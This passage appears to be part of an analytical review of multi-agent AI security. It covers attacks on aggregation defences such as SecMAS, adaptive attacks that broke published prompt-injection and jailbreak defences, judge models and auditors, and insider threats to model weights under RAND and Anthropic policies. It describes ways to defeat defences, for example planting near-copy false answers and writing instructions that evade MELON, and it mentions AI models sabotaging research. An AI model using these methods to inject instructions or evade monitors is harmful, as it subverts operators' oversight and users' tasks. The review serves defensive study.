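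An attacker who knows the defence's rule only roughly can do nearly as well as one who knows it exactly. Wang and colleagues had the attacker practise on one rule and then attack a different one. The attacker knew the honest agents' answers and the manager's model. They tested two versions of CP-WBFT, one that uses self-reported confidence and one in which a trained model estimates the confidence of each answer. An attacker who practised on the trained-model version beat the self-reported version 94 per cent of the time, while practice on unrelated rules gave success rates of 43 to 55 per cent.

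DecentLLMs would have looked fairly safe if tested only against older attacks. Three of these, which prompt a model for malicious answers without optimising them, succeeded on 8 to 10 per cent of the legal tasks. Jo and Park's own test had put the hostile agents among the evaluators, whereas in this test the evaluators are honest but still choose the malicious answer.

### How SecMAS chooses an answer

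SecMAS applies Krum's idea to text. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, or vector, so that answers with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors align, from −1 to 1, where 1 means the same direction. An answer's score is the sum of its similarities to its m − f − 2 nearest neighbours, the same number Krum uses, where m is the number of agents in the group and f is the number of hostile agents the defender allows for. The manager takes the answer with the highest score.

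With m = 10 and f = 2, each answer's score uses its six nearest neighbours. Suppose the honest answers all have a similarity of 0.8 to one another, and the two hostile agents send the same false answer, which has a similarity of 0.3 to the honest ones. An honest answer scores 6 × 0.8 = 4.8. Each false answer scores 1 for its similarity to the other false answer and 5 × 0.3 for its similarity to five honest answers, a total of 2.5, so an honest answer wins.

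Wang and colleagues prove a guarantee for this rule. They assume that honest answers cluster around the correct one: the chance that an honest answer's similarity to the correct answer exceeds 1 − ε is greater than 1 − exp(−ε²/2σ²), where a small σ means a tight cluster. Then the chosen answer, even if it comes from a hostile agent, has a similarity to the correct one of more than

1 − C²ε, where C = 1 + 2√((m − f − 2)/(m − 2f − 1))

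with a probability of more than 1 − m·exp(−ε²/2σ²). The argument is that if every honest answer is close to the truth, the honest answers are also close to one another and all score highly. A lie has to match those scores. It has at most f − 1 accomplices, so it must earn part of its score from honest neighbours, which it can do only by being close to at least one of them and therefore fairly close to the truth.

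For m = 10 and f = 2, C is about 3.19 and the limit is 1 − 10.2ε. No similarity can be below −1, so the guarantee rules nothing out once ε exceeds 0.196. A useful guarantee would at least rule out the wrong answers an attacker would want. In the experiments, correct final answers had a similarity of about 0.3 to the attacker's chosen ones. The limit stays above 0.3 only if ε is below about 0.07, so all the honest answers must have a similarity of at least 0.93 to the correct one. For 95 per cent confidence, σ would have to be about 0.02, and at least half of the honest answers would then have a similarity above 0.97 to the correct one.

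The experiments suggest a much looser cluster. Without any attack, the team's final answers had an average similarity of about 0.8 to the reference answers. The guarantee concerns subtasks, and Wang and colleagues describe the similarities for those only as relatively high. If they are also around 0.8, the limit is about −1, which guarantees nothing. Adding agents would not help much, because C cannot fall below 3 if the defender allows for even one hostile agent.

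A companion theorem limits how similar the chosen answer can be to the attacker's target. This limit becomes useless at the same point, when ε reaches about 0.07 in this example. The paper states the theorem for every positive ε, but beyond that point the last step of the proof is invalid because it squares an inequality with a negative side.

### Whether honest agents agree, and how many are hostile

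The choice of tasks favoured the assumption that honest answers cluster near the truth. Wang and colleagues replaced an existing collection of tasks, because it was open-ended, with tasks that each have one checkable answer. GPT-5.6-Sol wrote the tasks and the reference answers, and they kept only those that Claude Opus 5 verified. The honest agents ran on six models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and two others from the same family, so they were likely to agree with the reference answers. On harder or more open questions, honest answers may scatter, or most of the agents may make the same mistake, which SecMAS would then favour. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee may not hold under such conditions and that stronger defence-aware attacks might then succeed.

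The defender also has to choose f. In the main experiments, f was 2, the same as the number of hostile agents. In a separate test, also with two hostile agents, SecMAS was vulnerable with f = 1 and safe with f from 2 to 4, and raising f barely affected answer quality. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest that developers who don't know how many agents are hostile set f to m/2 − 1, which is 4 in a group of ten.

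The guarantee doesn't explain the failure at f = 1. With f = 1, each score uses seven neighbours, and every honest answer still has seven honest companions. For f = 1 and two hostile agents, the same proof gives a limit of 1 − 10.0ε, slightly better than the limit for f = 2. Something other than the theorem must have caused the difference between failure and safety in the experiment.

Setting f to 4 also has a drawback that could not show up in the test. It weakens the limit to 1 − 25ε and leaves only four neighbours in each score. If four agents are hostile and send the same lie, each lie in the example above scores 3 + 0.3 = 3.3, against 3.2 for an honest answer, so the lie wins. With only two hostile agents, as in the test, it scores 1.9. Wang and colleagues separately varied the number of hostile agents and report very low attack success against SecMAS when three in ten were hostile.

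### The attack designed for SecMAS

For the defence-aware test, the surrogate manager used SecMAS, and the model that wrote the lies received a description of how the rule works. Even with this knowledge of the defence, the attack succeeded on no more than two tasks out of 100 in any subject. The same search had beaten DecentLLMs on about nine tasks in ten, so this test is much more demanding than one that reuses existing attacks.

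However, the search favoured large errors. The scoring model rated results higher the further they were from the truth, and the targeted attacks aimed at answers that differed substantially from the correct one. SecMAS is good at rejecting such answers but should be worse at rejecting small changes, because two answers that differ in a single figure can have almost the same embedding. If both hostile agents sent the same near-copy of a typical honest answer, with a similarity of 0.8 to the others, each copy would score 1 + 5 × 0.8 = 5.0 and beat the honest answers' 4.8. Fang and colleagues defeated Krum in much the same way, by submitting other updates close to a poisoned one. One altered figure could ruin a financial or medical answer without violating the guarantee, which concerns similarity rather than correctness.

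### An insider who studies its neighbours

The best-informed attacker in Wang and colleagues' tests reads every honest answer. *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) limits the attacker to what an ordinary member sees, which is its neighbours' messages and decisions. The attacker cannot change its neighbours' instructions or memory, and it tries to stop the honest agents from agreeing while passing as one of them. This limit on what the attacker sees differs from the F-local bound described earlier, which restricts where hostile agents may sit in a network.

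In the test game, three honest agents and one insider, all running GPT-4o, started at random whole-number positions from 0 to 20. The honest agents had ten rounds to gather at a single position, and prompts made each of them stubborn, suggestible or neutral. The insider learned a surrogate model of its neighbours from 1,000 recorded games, in which a hostile agent had picked positions at random. The surrogate predicted a neighbour's exact next position 53 to 62 per cent of the time, depending on the neighbour's personality. The insider then trained against the surrogate by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards, so it did not have to play thousands of games against real language models.

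| Fourth agent | Games in which honest agents agreed | Average length in rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Extra neutral agent | 95% | 4.3 |
| Insider that a prompt told to disrupt | 86% | 4.6 |
| Trained insider, told the personalities | 83% | 4.9 |
| Trained insider, guessing the personalities | 84% | 4.9 |

An insider clearly does harm in this game, but the evidence that training makes it more harmful is weak. The trained insider prevented agreement in 13 more games out of 500 than the prompted one, and did better in only five of the ten mixtures of personalities. Sun and colleagues call these results preliminary.

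Telling the insider the agents' personalities helped it very little, because it could identify all of them correctly after watching one game. That was easy with three exaggerated types it had already met in training. It did need the 1,000 practice games with the same kinds of agent. The group was also so small that the limit on the insider's view hardly mattered, though it might matter a good deal in a large network.

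### One link in a chain

*Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou et al., 2026) studies teams with no manager. Each agent does what it can of the task, then passes the rest to another agent of its choice, until one decides the work is finished and answers the user. A hostile agent sees the user's task, the work done so far, and the names and advertised skills of the other agents, but not the network as a whole or messages between others. It can send any message, refuse to act or stall, but it cannot forge another agent's messages. Hostile agents do not work together.

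The experiments used AgentNet, an existing system of this type, with four agents and 20 puzzles, each tried five times. No agent could solve a puzzle alone because each held only some of the facts. One agent, chosen at random, was hostile. Without an attack, agents running gpt-6.1-sol answered 91 per cent correctly. The table covers attacks meant to produce a wrong answer on tasks that the team otherwise got right. The fourth column is the product of the second and third.

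| What the hostile agent does | Tasks that reach it | Spoiled if they reach it | Spoiled overall | Culprit among the auditor's suspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns a wrong answer itself | 71% | 100% | 71% | 100% |
| Tells another agent to return one | 73% | 86% | 63% | 99% |
| Passes on a false intermediate result | 71% | 46% | 33% | 83% |
| Rewrites the user's task | 69% | 100% | 69% | 100% |
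| Tampers with the record of earlier work | 74% | 43% | 32% | 100% |

This attacker knows far less than ReMA's and needs no optimisation, yet it can spoil every task that reaches it. A chain has no aggregation rule to get past, so one agent can decide the result alone, and the main limit on the attacker is whether it receives the task. Similarly, ReMA always succeeded when Wang and colleagues cut their groups to a single agent.

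Other attacks raised costs or extracted secrets. Padding the task with useless text made the agents read 7.7 times as much. Asking another agent for its stored past tasks recovered 94 per cent of the text it had retrieved as relevant, though not its whole memory. Requests for an agent's standing instructions almost always failed against gpt-6.1-sol, but the smaller Qwen3.8-27B revealed about a third of their text.

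The defence is a signed record. The user signs the task, a list of permitted agents and a deadline. Each agent signs its message and includes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the previous message, so nobody can secretly alter or remove an earlier step. The receiving agents' checks catch four of the 13 attacks while the task is running, but only narrow the blame to the two agents on either side of the faulty link. For the other nine, an auditor reads the record afterwards with the help of a language model and names one agent, correctly 97 per cent of the time on average.

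That figure measures how well the auditor identifies an attacker, not how well it detects that there is one. Its instructions say that exactly one agent is an adversary and require it to name one, and every record in the test contained an attack. Laws and colleagues intend users to call the auditor when they suspect that something has gone wrong. But 9 per cent of the answers were wrong with no attacker present, and if a user asked about one of those, the auditor would name an honest agent. The records also came from unaware attacks, made on the undefended system. An agent that knew an auditor would read its messages could word them differently or try to make a neighbour look guilty.

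### A judge the attacker does not know about

*Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (Ge, 2026) explicitly excludes attackers who know the defence from its threat model. The attacker can plant instructions in an agent's input, poison a shared knowledge base or publish a malicious plugin, but knows nothing about the judge, a language model that compares each action an agent proposes with the original task and blocks those that don't fit. Ge leaves attackers who optimise against a known judge to future work.

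Ge tested five models as judges but explicitly excluded attackers who know the judge, so the results are not worst-case figures. The judges blocked 93.0 to 98.5 per cent of the harmful actions that came from planted instructions or poisoned knowledge. Malicious plugins were harder to catch, at 75 to 94 per cent for the judges that didn't also block too many legitimate actions. Four of the five judges are models that anyone can download, so an attacker who learned which one was in use could practise on a private copy, much as ReMA practises on a surrogate manager.

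Making the judge stricter would block more legitimate actions. Even at its current setting, if one action in 100 were malicious, only 22.7 per cent of the actions blocked by the best local judge would be real attacks.

### Stating what must stay trusted

These defences rest on different assumptions, which their headline figures do not show. *SoK: When Safe Agents Fail Together* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems and proposes a five-part "defense contract", which should specify the attack path a defence interrupts, what it can observe, where and when it can intervene, what must stay trustworthy, and what it can repair if it fails. The fourth part, the trust boundary, may include a trusted coordinator, authenticated identities, complete logs, an honest majority or a fixed set of members.

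Filled in for the three defences above, two parts of the contract would read roughly like this:

| Defence | What must stay trusted | What it can repair |
|---|---|---|
| SecMAS | The manager, the embedding model, and enough honest agents who give similar answers | Nothing |
| Signed record | The auditor, the users, the register of keys, and honest agents who hand over their records | Nothing, but it names suspects |
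| Ge's judge | The judge model and the program that enforces its verdicts | Nothing, but a log supports later investigation |

Yang and colleagues also warn that a tolerated fraction of hostile agents means little unless the system controls who may join. SecMAS's guarantee requires at least 2f + 2 agents when f are hostile, so it holds for a group of ten with two hostile agents. An attacker who could enrol five more would control seven of 15, and the guarantee would lapse because seven hostile agents require a group of at least 16. This is a practical concern when agents can create other agents. They add that agents with the same model or the same sources may agree without providing independent evidence, which is also the main doubt about SecMAS's assumption on honest answers.

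None of the five parts covers what the attacker knows about the defence. A developer could record this under the trust boundary by listing what must stay secret. The entry for Ge's judge would then include the name of the model, and a buyer could ask how long the developer expects to keep the name secret and what happens when it gets out.

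## Twelve published defences tested by attackers who knew them

Ge's tests left out attackers who know the judge. Other researchers have tested many published defences against attackers who know the defence, and most of the defences failed. The attacker in these tests controls no agents and only supplies an input, such as a picture, a question or the text of an email. Its success therefore depends on what it knows, what it can observe and how well it searches.

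### Image classifiers in 2018

The practice grew out of research on image classifiers, which an attacker can fool by altering a picture slightly. The usual attack computes a gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error, then changes the picture slightly and repeats the process. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from papers accepted in 2018 by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of the defences made the gradient useless, for example by adding randomness or a processing step that has no gradient. The usual attack then failed, although pictures that would fool the classifier still existed. The researchers approximated the missing gradients and averaged over the randomness, which broke six of these defences completely and one partly.

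All nine papers claimed robustness against white-box attackers, who are assumed to know the defence fully. The seven whose defences failed had not tested them with an attack that could use that knowledge. One defence resized and padded each picture at random. Its developers measured 32.8 per cent accuracy under their strongest attack, and dismissed an attack that covered more of the random choices as computationally "impossible". Athalye, Carlini and Wagner carried out such an attack, and accuracy fell to zero.

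*On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (Athalye and Carlini, 2018) then reduced the accuracy of two more defended classifiers to zero. The paper proposing one of these defences had described its tests as "oblivious" attacks, another name for unaware ones. Carlini and Wagner had earlier defined the oblivious attacker as an extremely weak one, to show that some defences failed even against it. Athalye and Carlini write that security against oblivious attacks is "not useful", because any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place.

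This defence cleans each picture with a neural network before classifying it. Athalye and Carlini beat it by running a standard, unmodified attack through the cleaner and the classifier together. They needed a copy of the cleaner, which its developers had published, as well as knowledge of the design.

### Twelve defences of language models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that researchers working on language models have forgotten these lessons. They write that most developers now test a defence against a fixed list of old attacks or a general-purpose algorithm run with little computing power. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences.

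Two of the defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop jailbreaks, and the other ten are meant to stop prompt injection:

| Defence | How it works | Attacks used |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Search, people |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Search, people |
| RPO | Adds a prompt optimised against known jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning, gradient |
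| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of injections | Reinforcement learning |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injections | Search, people |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | A separate model flags suspicious text | Search, people |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret key | Reinforcement learning |
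| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for repeated actions | Search, people |

The four kinds of attacker differed in what they knew, what they could observe and how much effort they spent:

| Attack | Knowledge of the defence | What the attacker observed | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | White-box access | The model's internal calculations | 500 steps of 512 queries in the method's original form |
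| Reinforcement learning | The method section of the defence's paper | Outputs, and a score based partly on the model's word probabilities | 32 sessions of five attempts per task |
| Automated search | Full details for MELON | Outputs, and any detector's verdict and confidence | Up to 800 queries per task |
| People | None | The agent's reasoning and actions, live | Over 500 entrants competing for $20,000 |

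In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model without safety training proposed inputs and was rewarded for those that scored well. In the automated search, a language model rewrote the most promising earlier attempts. Nasr and colleagues describe giving this model the details of only one defence, MELON, and did not tell the contestants that a defence might be present. Much of the testing therefore relied less on knowledge of the defences' designs than the paper's argument for defence-aware attacks might suggest.

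Most of the original papers reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded 96 to 98 per cent of the time against RPO and every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign rose from 2 to 96 per cent. The attack on Data Sentinel got past the detector in every case and made the model do the attacker's task with over 80 per cent accuracy.

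The other seven defences protected agents in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent with tools such as email and a calendar comes across planted instructions. The fixed attack is a standard text supplied with the benchmark.

| Defence | Gemini-2.5 Pro, fixed attack → search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack → search | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini-2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 74% |
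| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% | 58% |

As a group, human contestants did better than the search. At least one contestant succeeded on each of the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both attempted, while the search succeeded on 69 per cent. The comparison favours the contestants, because hundreds of them could try each combination and the search had one run. Three people attempted all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded on 75 per cent, and the other two did worse than the search.

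### Knowledge, feedback or effort

These success rates could have risen because the attackers knew the design, got feedback from the system, or tried harder. In the row without a defence, replacing the fixed text with a search raised success from 30 to 100 per cent on Gemini-2.5 Pro and from 0 to 75 per cent on GPT-5 Mini. Feedback and effort must account for that increase, because there was no design to know.

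The same row shows that the fixed text never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so the zeros for that model are no evidence of how well the defences work. Comparing the search's success rate with and without each defence is more informative. On GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting lowered that rate from 75 to 47 per cent, and PIGuard lowered it to 49. Both defences gave some protection, but far too little to rely on, and PIGuard also nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks that the Gemini agent completed. Small differences in the table mean little, because results varied considerably between runs of the search.

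Only the test of MELON measures separately how much knowing the design helps an attacker. MELON runs the agent a second time, with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent takes the same action again, the instruction for it probably came from that untrusted text. On an agent running Llama-3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76 per cent of the time when given no information about MELON and 95 per cent when given full details. Without any defence it succeeded every time, so MELON stopped about a quarter of the attacks when its design was secret and a twentieth when the attacker knew it.

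The informed attacker wrote instructions that took effect only in the first run. It knew the wording of the substitute request, but some of the successful attacks needed only a second run with a different task. Changing the wording, as a defender would change a key in Kerckhoffs's sense, would probably not have stopped those attacks.

In most of the other results, knowing the defence's design was neither necessary nor sufficient for an attack to succeed. The contestants won without knowing it. The attacker that faced Data Sentinel had the paper's method section from the start, but its early attempts failed, and it improved only after several rounds of feedback.

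The contestants also complicate the 2018 verdict on oblivious attacks. They did not know about the defences, so their attacks were by definition unaware, but they practised on the defended system and could see what worked. The oblivious attacker of 2018 had no such feedback because it prepared its pictures on an undefended classifier. A defence that withstands that attacker may still fail against someone who does not know about it but can keep trying.

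### Fitting an attack to an agent's defence

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, also measured how much knowing the defence helps an attacker. They tested eight defences on agents built on two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B. The attacker had white-box access to the agent and the defence, and used gradient methods to find text that made the agent carry out a planted instruction. Attacks fitted to each defence succeeded more than half the time in every case. Plain planted instructions had succeeded 56 per cent of the time on the undefended Vicuna agent and 9 per cent on the undefended Llama agent.

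Zhan and colleagues also tested two of the defences with text they had optimised against the undefended agent. One rejects improbable-looking text, and the other rewords outside text before the agent reads it.

| Defence | Agent | Optimised without the defence | Optimised against the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Vicuna-7B | 24% | 76% |
| Filter | Llama3-8B | 22% | 61% |
| Rewording | Vicuna-7B | 53% | 79% |
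| Rewording | Llama3-8B | 8% | 54% |

The attacker had full access to the agent in both columns, so the gain of 26 to 52 points came from taking the defence into account. The attacker knew the defence's design and also had a working copy to optimise against. The fitted attacks also used different methods, and the one against rewording optimised two pieces of text instead of one, so some of the gain may reflect extra effort.

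Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test attackers with less access or combinations of defences. They also did not measure how much the defences interfere with normal work.

### What feedback adds

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, come closest to isolating the effect of feedback. Their benchmark has 21 scenarios in which one language model does a job, such as reviewing expenses or sorting support tickets, and another tries to make it break a rule. The attacker gets up to 15 rounds and sees the replies to its earlier attempts, while the defender starts fresh each round. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, for a total of 945 contests.

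In the first round, the attacker succeeded in 0 per cent of contests against Claude and GPT-5.4 and 1 per cent against Gemini. Over 15 rounds, it succeeded in 7.9, 9.5 and 16.8 per cent respectively. (Jain and colleagues' ICML conference abstract gives a slightly higher range, 8.3 to 19.0 per cent.) In a one-round test, these models would therefore appear almost perfectly safe. The success rate was still rising at round 15, so more rounds would probably have produced more failures.

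This comparison mixes the effect of feedback with the effect of repeated attempts, because attackers who get 15 rounds of feedback also get 15 attempts. Jain and colleagues separated the two on three scenarios by giving every attacker 15 attempts but hiding the history from half of them. Attackers who could see the history won 13 of 36 contests. The others won none in about 540 attempts.

The attackers without history could not see their own earlier attempts either, so they may have kept trying much the same thing. A fairer test of feedback would show them their earlier attempts and hide only the replies. Two of the 13 wins are also doubtful, because the defender approved code that the attacker had already repaired.

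Together, these experiments give reasonable evidence that feedback matters a great deal, and that knowing the design can matter as much for particular defences. They provide less evidence about the effect of attacker effort. The search by Nasr and colleagues mostly stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, which suggests that more queries of the same kind would add little. The team expects that several parallel runs would break GPT-5 Mini more often, but did not test this.

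### Whether the attacker gets too much

An operator could object that no real attacker gets this much access. A monitored service can limit queries, suspend accounts and keep its detector's confidence scores private. Someone who plants instructions in an email normally can't see the recipient's agent reason about them. For Data Sentinel, the attacker's score even depended on the secret key, although an attacker with a copy of the detector could compute a similar score with its own key.

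Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether each defence works, not how hard it is to break. They follow the convention in security research of assuming an attacker who knows the design and has ample computing power. They accept that a defence may rely on the amount of computation needed to break it, as much of cryptography does, but only if that amount is beyond current technology, and a few days on rented processors is not. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner similarly argued in 2018 that a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second.

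This answers the objection about computing power better than the one about queries. An attacker can buy computing power without the defender's knowledge, but each query to a live service passes through the defender's system. Jain and colleagues found that letting the defender remember earlier attempts reduced an unchanged attacker's success rate from 57 to 31 per cent. The rate fell to 15 per cent when they rewrote the attacker's instructions to suit a continuing conversation, but the attacker could have kept its old instructions, so the lower figure reflects a worse attack. Memory helps only if the defender can tell that the attempts come from the same person.

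A limit on queries would have to be strict, because successful searches needed a median of between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the model and defence. An attacker can also practise elsewhere. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful series of attacks, the attacks worked again in 67 per cent of trials on the same model and 12 per cent of trials on a different one. Monitoring therefore protects a service much less if the attacker can download or rent its model and defence than if the attacker can get hold of neither.

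### A defence that held up better

Nasr and colleagues left out defences that make an agent plan all its actions before it reads any untrusted text, because their attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen tasks. They also say that such defences suit only some kinds of work. In a comparison in *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), one of these defences, CaMeL, stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 30 per cent of ordinary tasks, against 64 per cent with no defence.

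AgentSys tries to keep untrusted text away from the main agent without fixing the plan in advance. Before the main agent uses a tool, it lists the items it needs back, such as a name and an email address. A temporary worker agent reads what the tool returns and passes back only a short structured record. If the worker proposes an action with outside effects, such as sending a message, another model compares the action with the user's request without seeing the untrusted text. If that model rejects the action, the system removes from the text anything that looks like an instruction, and the worker tries again.

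With GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model, the agent completed 64 per cent of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, the same as without a defence. The fixed attack succeeded 0.78 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent on the undefended agent. That low rate alone is weak evidence, because the fixed attack succeeded only 0.85 per cent of the time against PIGuard and 0.89 per cent against MELON in the same comparison, while the search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded against both about half the time or more.

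Wen and colleagues also ran two defence-aware attacks in four settings. One was a single handwritten instruction that told the worker to add an extra item to its record, and it succeeded 1.43 per cent of the time on average. The other used PAIR, an existing method in which a language model refines an attack after each failure, and averaged 2.06 per cent. In banking, the worst setting, PAIR succeeded 6.9 per cent of the time.

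These tests covered only one model and used a general-purpose algorithm of the kind that Nasr and colleagues consider too weak, with no reinforcement learning and no human contest. The design of AgentSys is a better reason to expect it to keep working. Isolating the untrusted text kept the fixed attack's success rate to 2.19 per cent even with both the checking model and the removal step switched off, and knowing about the isolation does not let an attacker undo it.

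However, the isolation is incomplete. The main agent accepts any record in the right format, even if it contains items the agent did not ask for. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can also hide instructions inside a permitted item, such as a name. A search like the one that beat MELON could target both weaknesses.

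## Which insiders security standards and bank tests count

A researcher testing a defence can give the attacker any access the experiment requires, but a company protecting a real system has to decide which of its own people to guard against. Guarding against each additional kind of insider costs money and slows down work. In AI companies and banks, the compromised agents are employees and their accounts. An AI company's most important asset is often a model's weights, because anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

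### RAND's five grades of attacker

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the US research organisation RAND (2024) grades attacks by "operational capacity", a single scale that combines funding, expertise, staff, infrastructure and existing access. Each grade includes the capabilities of the grades below it. RAND pairs the five grades with five security levels, so a company at level 3 can probably stop attacks of grades 1 to 3.

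| Grade | Typical attackers | Measures at the matching level that bear on insiders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Staff get only the access they need |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Logs of sensitive actions, but insiders are outside the threat model |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | An insider-threat programme, and approval by several people for sensitive access |
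| 4 | Intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups in their standard operations | A stronger programme, and occasional integrity tests of employees |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Supervision of everyone who has access |

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including two specialists in insider threats, who helped to rate how feasible 38 methods of stealing weights would be for each grade of attacker. RAND generally placed a countermeasure at the lowest security level whose attackers could use the method it counters. Five of the methods work through people: bribery, extortion, placing a candidate in a job, putting pressure on the organisation, and using access that the organisation has approved. The experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk, but their ratings of these five methods varied much more than their ratings of ordinary hacking. Attackers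 have used most of the 38 methods, but the levels are based on expert judgement about what would stop attackers.

Insiders are hard to place on a single scale. A disgruntled employee may have no budget and no hacking skills, but already holds a password that a criminal group might need months to get. RAND puts the two in the same grade because defending against either takes a comparable investment, though the necessary measures only partly overlap. This grouping is reasonable for planning a budget, but it means a company can reach level 2 without planning for a hostile employee, even though RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a company at that level.

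From level 3 upwards, RAND tells defenders to assume that attackers have unexpected access or abilities. Attackers may be insiders, know of a software flaw that the defenders haven't found, or have studied the system for longer than its developers did. Kerckhoffs's assumption is that attackers know the design, and RAND adds that they may also have access. Measures that guard against employees also help against an outsider who has taken over an employee's account.

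RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that a company cannot secure the weights without drastically cutting the number of people with access, for instance to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. If each authorised person independently had a 0.1 per cent chance per year of stealing the weights or losing control of their account to a thief, the chance of at least one such event in a year would be about 3 per cent with 30 people and 63 per cent with 1,000.

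A company can also let employees use the weights without being able to copy them. At level 3, staff work through software that makes copying difficult, and at level 4, hardware limits how fast data can leave. If a model's weights take up two terabytes, copying them would take 23 days at one megabyte per second and more than six years at ten kilobytes per second. An insider who controlled an account could then not easily use it to copy the weights. The experts also disagreed about rate limits. Some considered them extremely useful and thought they would disrupt little work, while others considered them ineffective and very disruptive.

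Such limits do little to protect an idea that an employee can remember. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, apply RAND's five grades to the theft of techniques for building better models. The experts they consulted rated methods that work through people as highly feasible for every grade of attacker, including amateurs. The paper also counts employees who let something slip in conversation or at a conference as a major risk, so an insider need not be hostile. Yet insider-threat programmes again appear only from level 3, which seems inconsistent with the 2024 rule that a countermeasure belongs at the lowest level where the attack is feasible.

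RAND said in 2024 that no company could yet reach level 5. Its later report, *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, concludes that a facility built specially for running trained models could do so with proven technology. The facility would have fixed software, few connections and tightly restricted entry, so it would suit national security work better than a public service.

### The insiders Anthropic left out

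Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sets out its security commitments in a voluntary policy that it revises often. In the October 2024 version, it promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The safeguards for its more capable models, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), mainly addressed the risk that people with modest resources would use a model to make chemical or biological weapons.

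The ASL-3 security standard was meant to protect model weights from most theft attempts by criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, state programmes using untargeted methods, and Anthropic's own employees. It explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic amended a footnote on 14 May 2025 to exclude all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). Less sophisticated insiders stayed in scope unless a state had compromised them.

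Despite their similar names, RAND's level 3 and ASL-3 treat skilled insiders differently. RAND's level 3 is supposed to cope with them because RAND rates each grade by its most capable members, while ASL-3 now leaves them out.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the reasons for the change. The weapons threat that ASL-3 addresses involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model. Anthropic thinks a universal jailbreak, one method that defeats the safeguards on many kinds of request, is more likely to cause this than theft. It adds that only a relatively small number of employees might be capable of stealing a model, so these employees do not significantly affect the risk. The standard also covers the threat that models capable of AI research will themselves carry out sabotage inside the company, which generally doesn't depend on theft.

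The small number of capable employees makes a theft less likely but does not limit the harm it would do, because one employee who published the weights would give everyone an unguarded model. The comparison with jailbreaks shows only that another risk is larger, not that the risk of theft is small. A developer can also block a jailbreak once it discovers it, but cannot recall leaked weights. Running a stolen model is cheap, and RAND estimated in 2024 that it would cost less than half a US cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Anthropic's argument is more convincing for models that can do AI research, where the attacker it fears is already inside and does not need to copy the model.

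The timing also invites criticism. In the same month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the ASL-3 standard, according to the company's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Because the policy made safeguards a condition of release, removing an attacker from the standard made that condition easier to meet. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a LessWrong forum discussion of the October 2024 version, one participant had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would keep its original security commitments for ASL-3.

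An insider who is out of scope may still face defences. In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding list of planned controls that included temporary access to weights, approval by more than one person, decoy weights to expose intruders, and simulated insider attacks. These controls could also hinder a sophisticated employee, but the exclusion meant that Anthropic no longer had to show they would be enough to stop one.

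### What the current policy covers

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. It replaces the list of required controls for future models with the arguments a developer should be able to make about safety. Which insiders those arguments must cover depends on what a model can do:

| What AI systems can do | Insiders in the recommendations for the whole industry |
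|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | None named, but developers should guard against opportunistic theft of weights |
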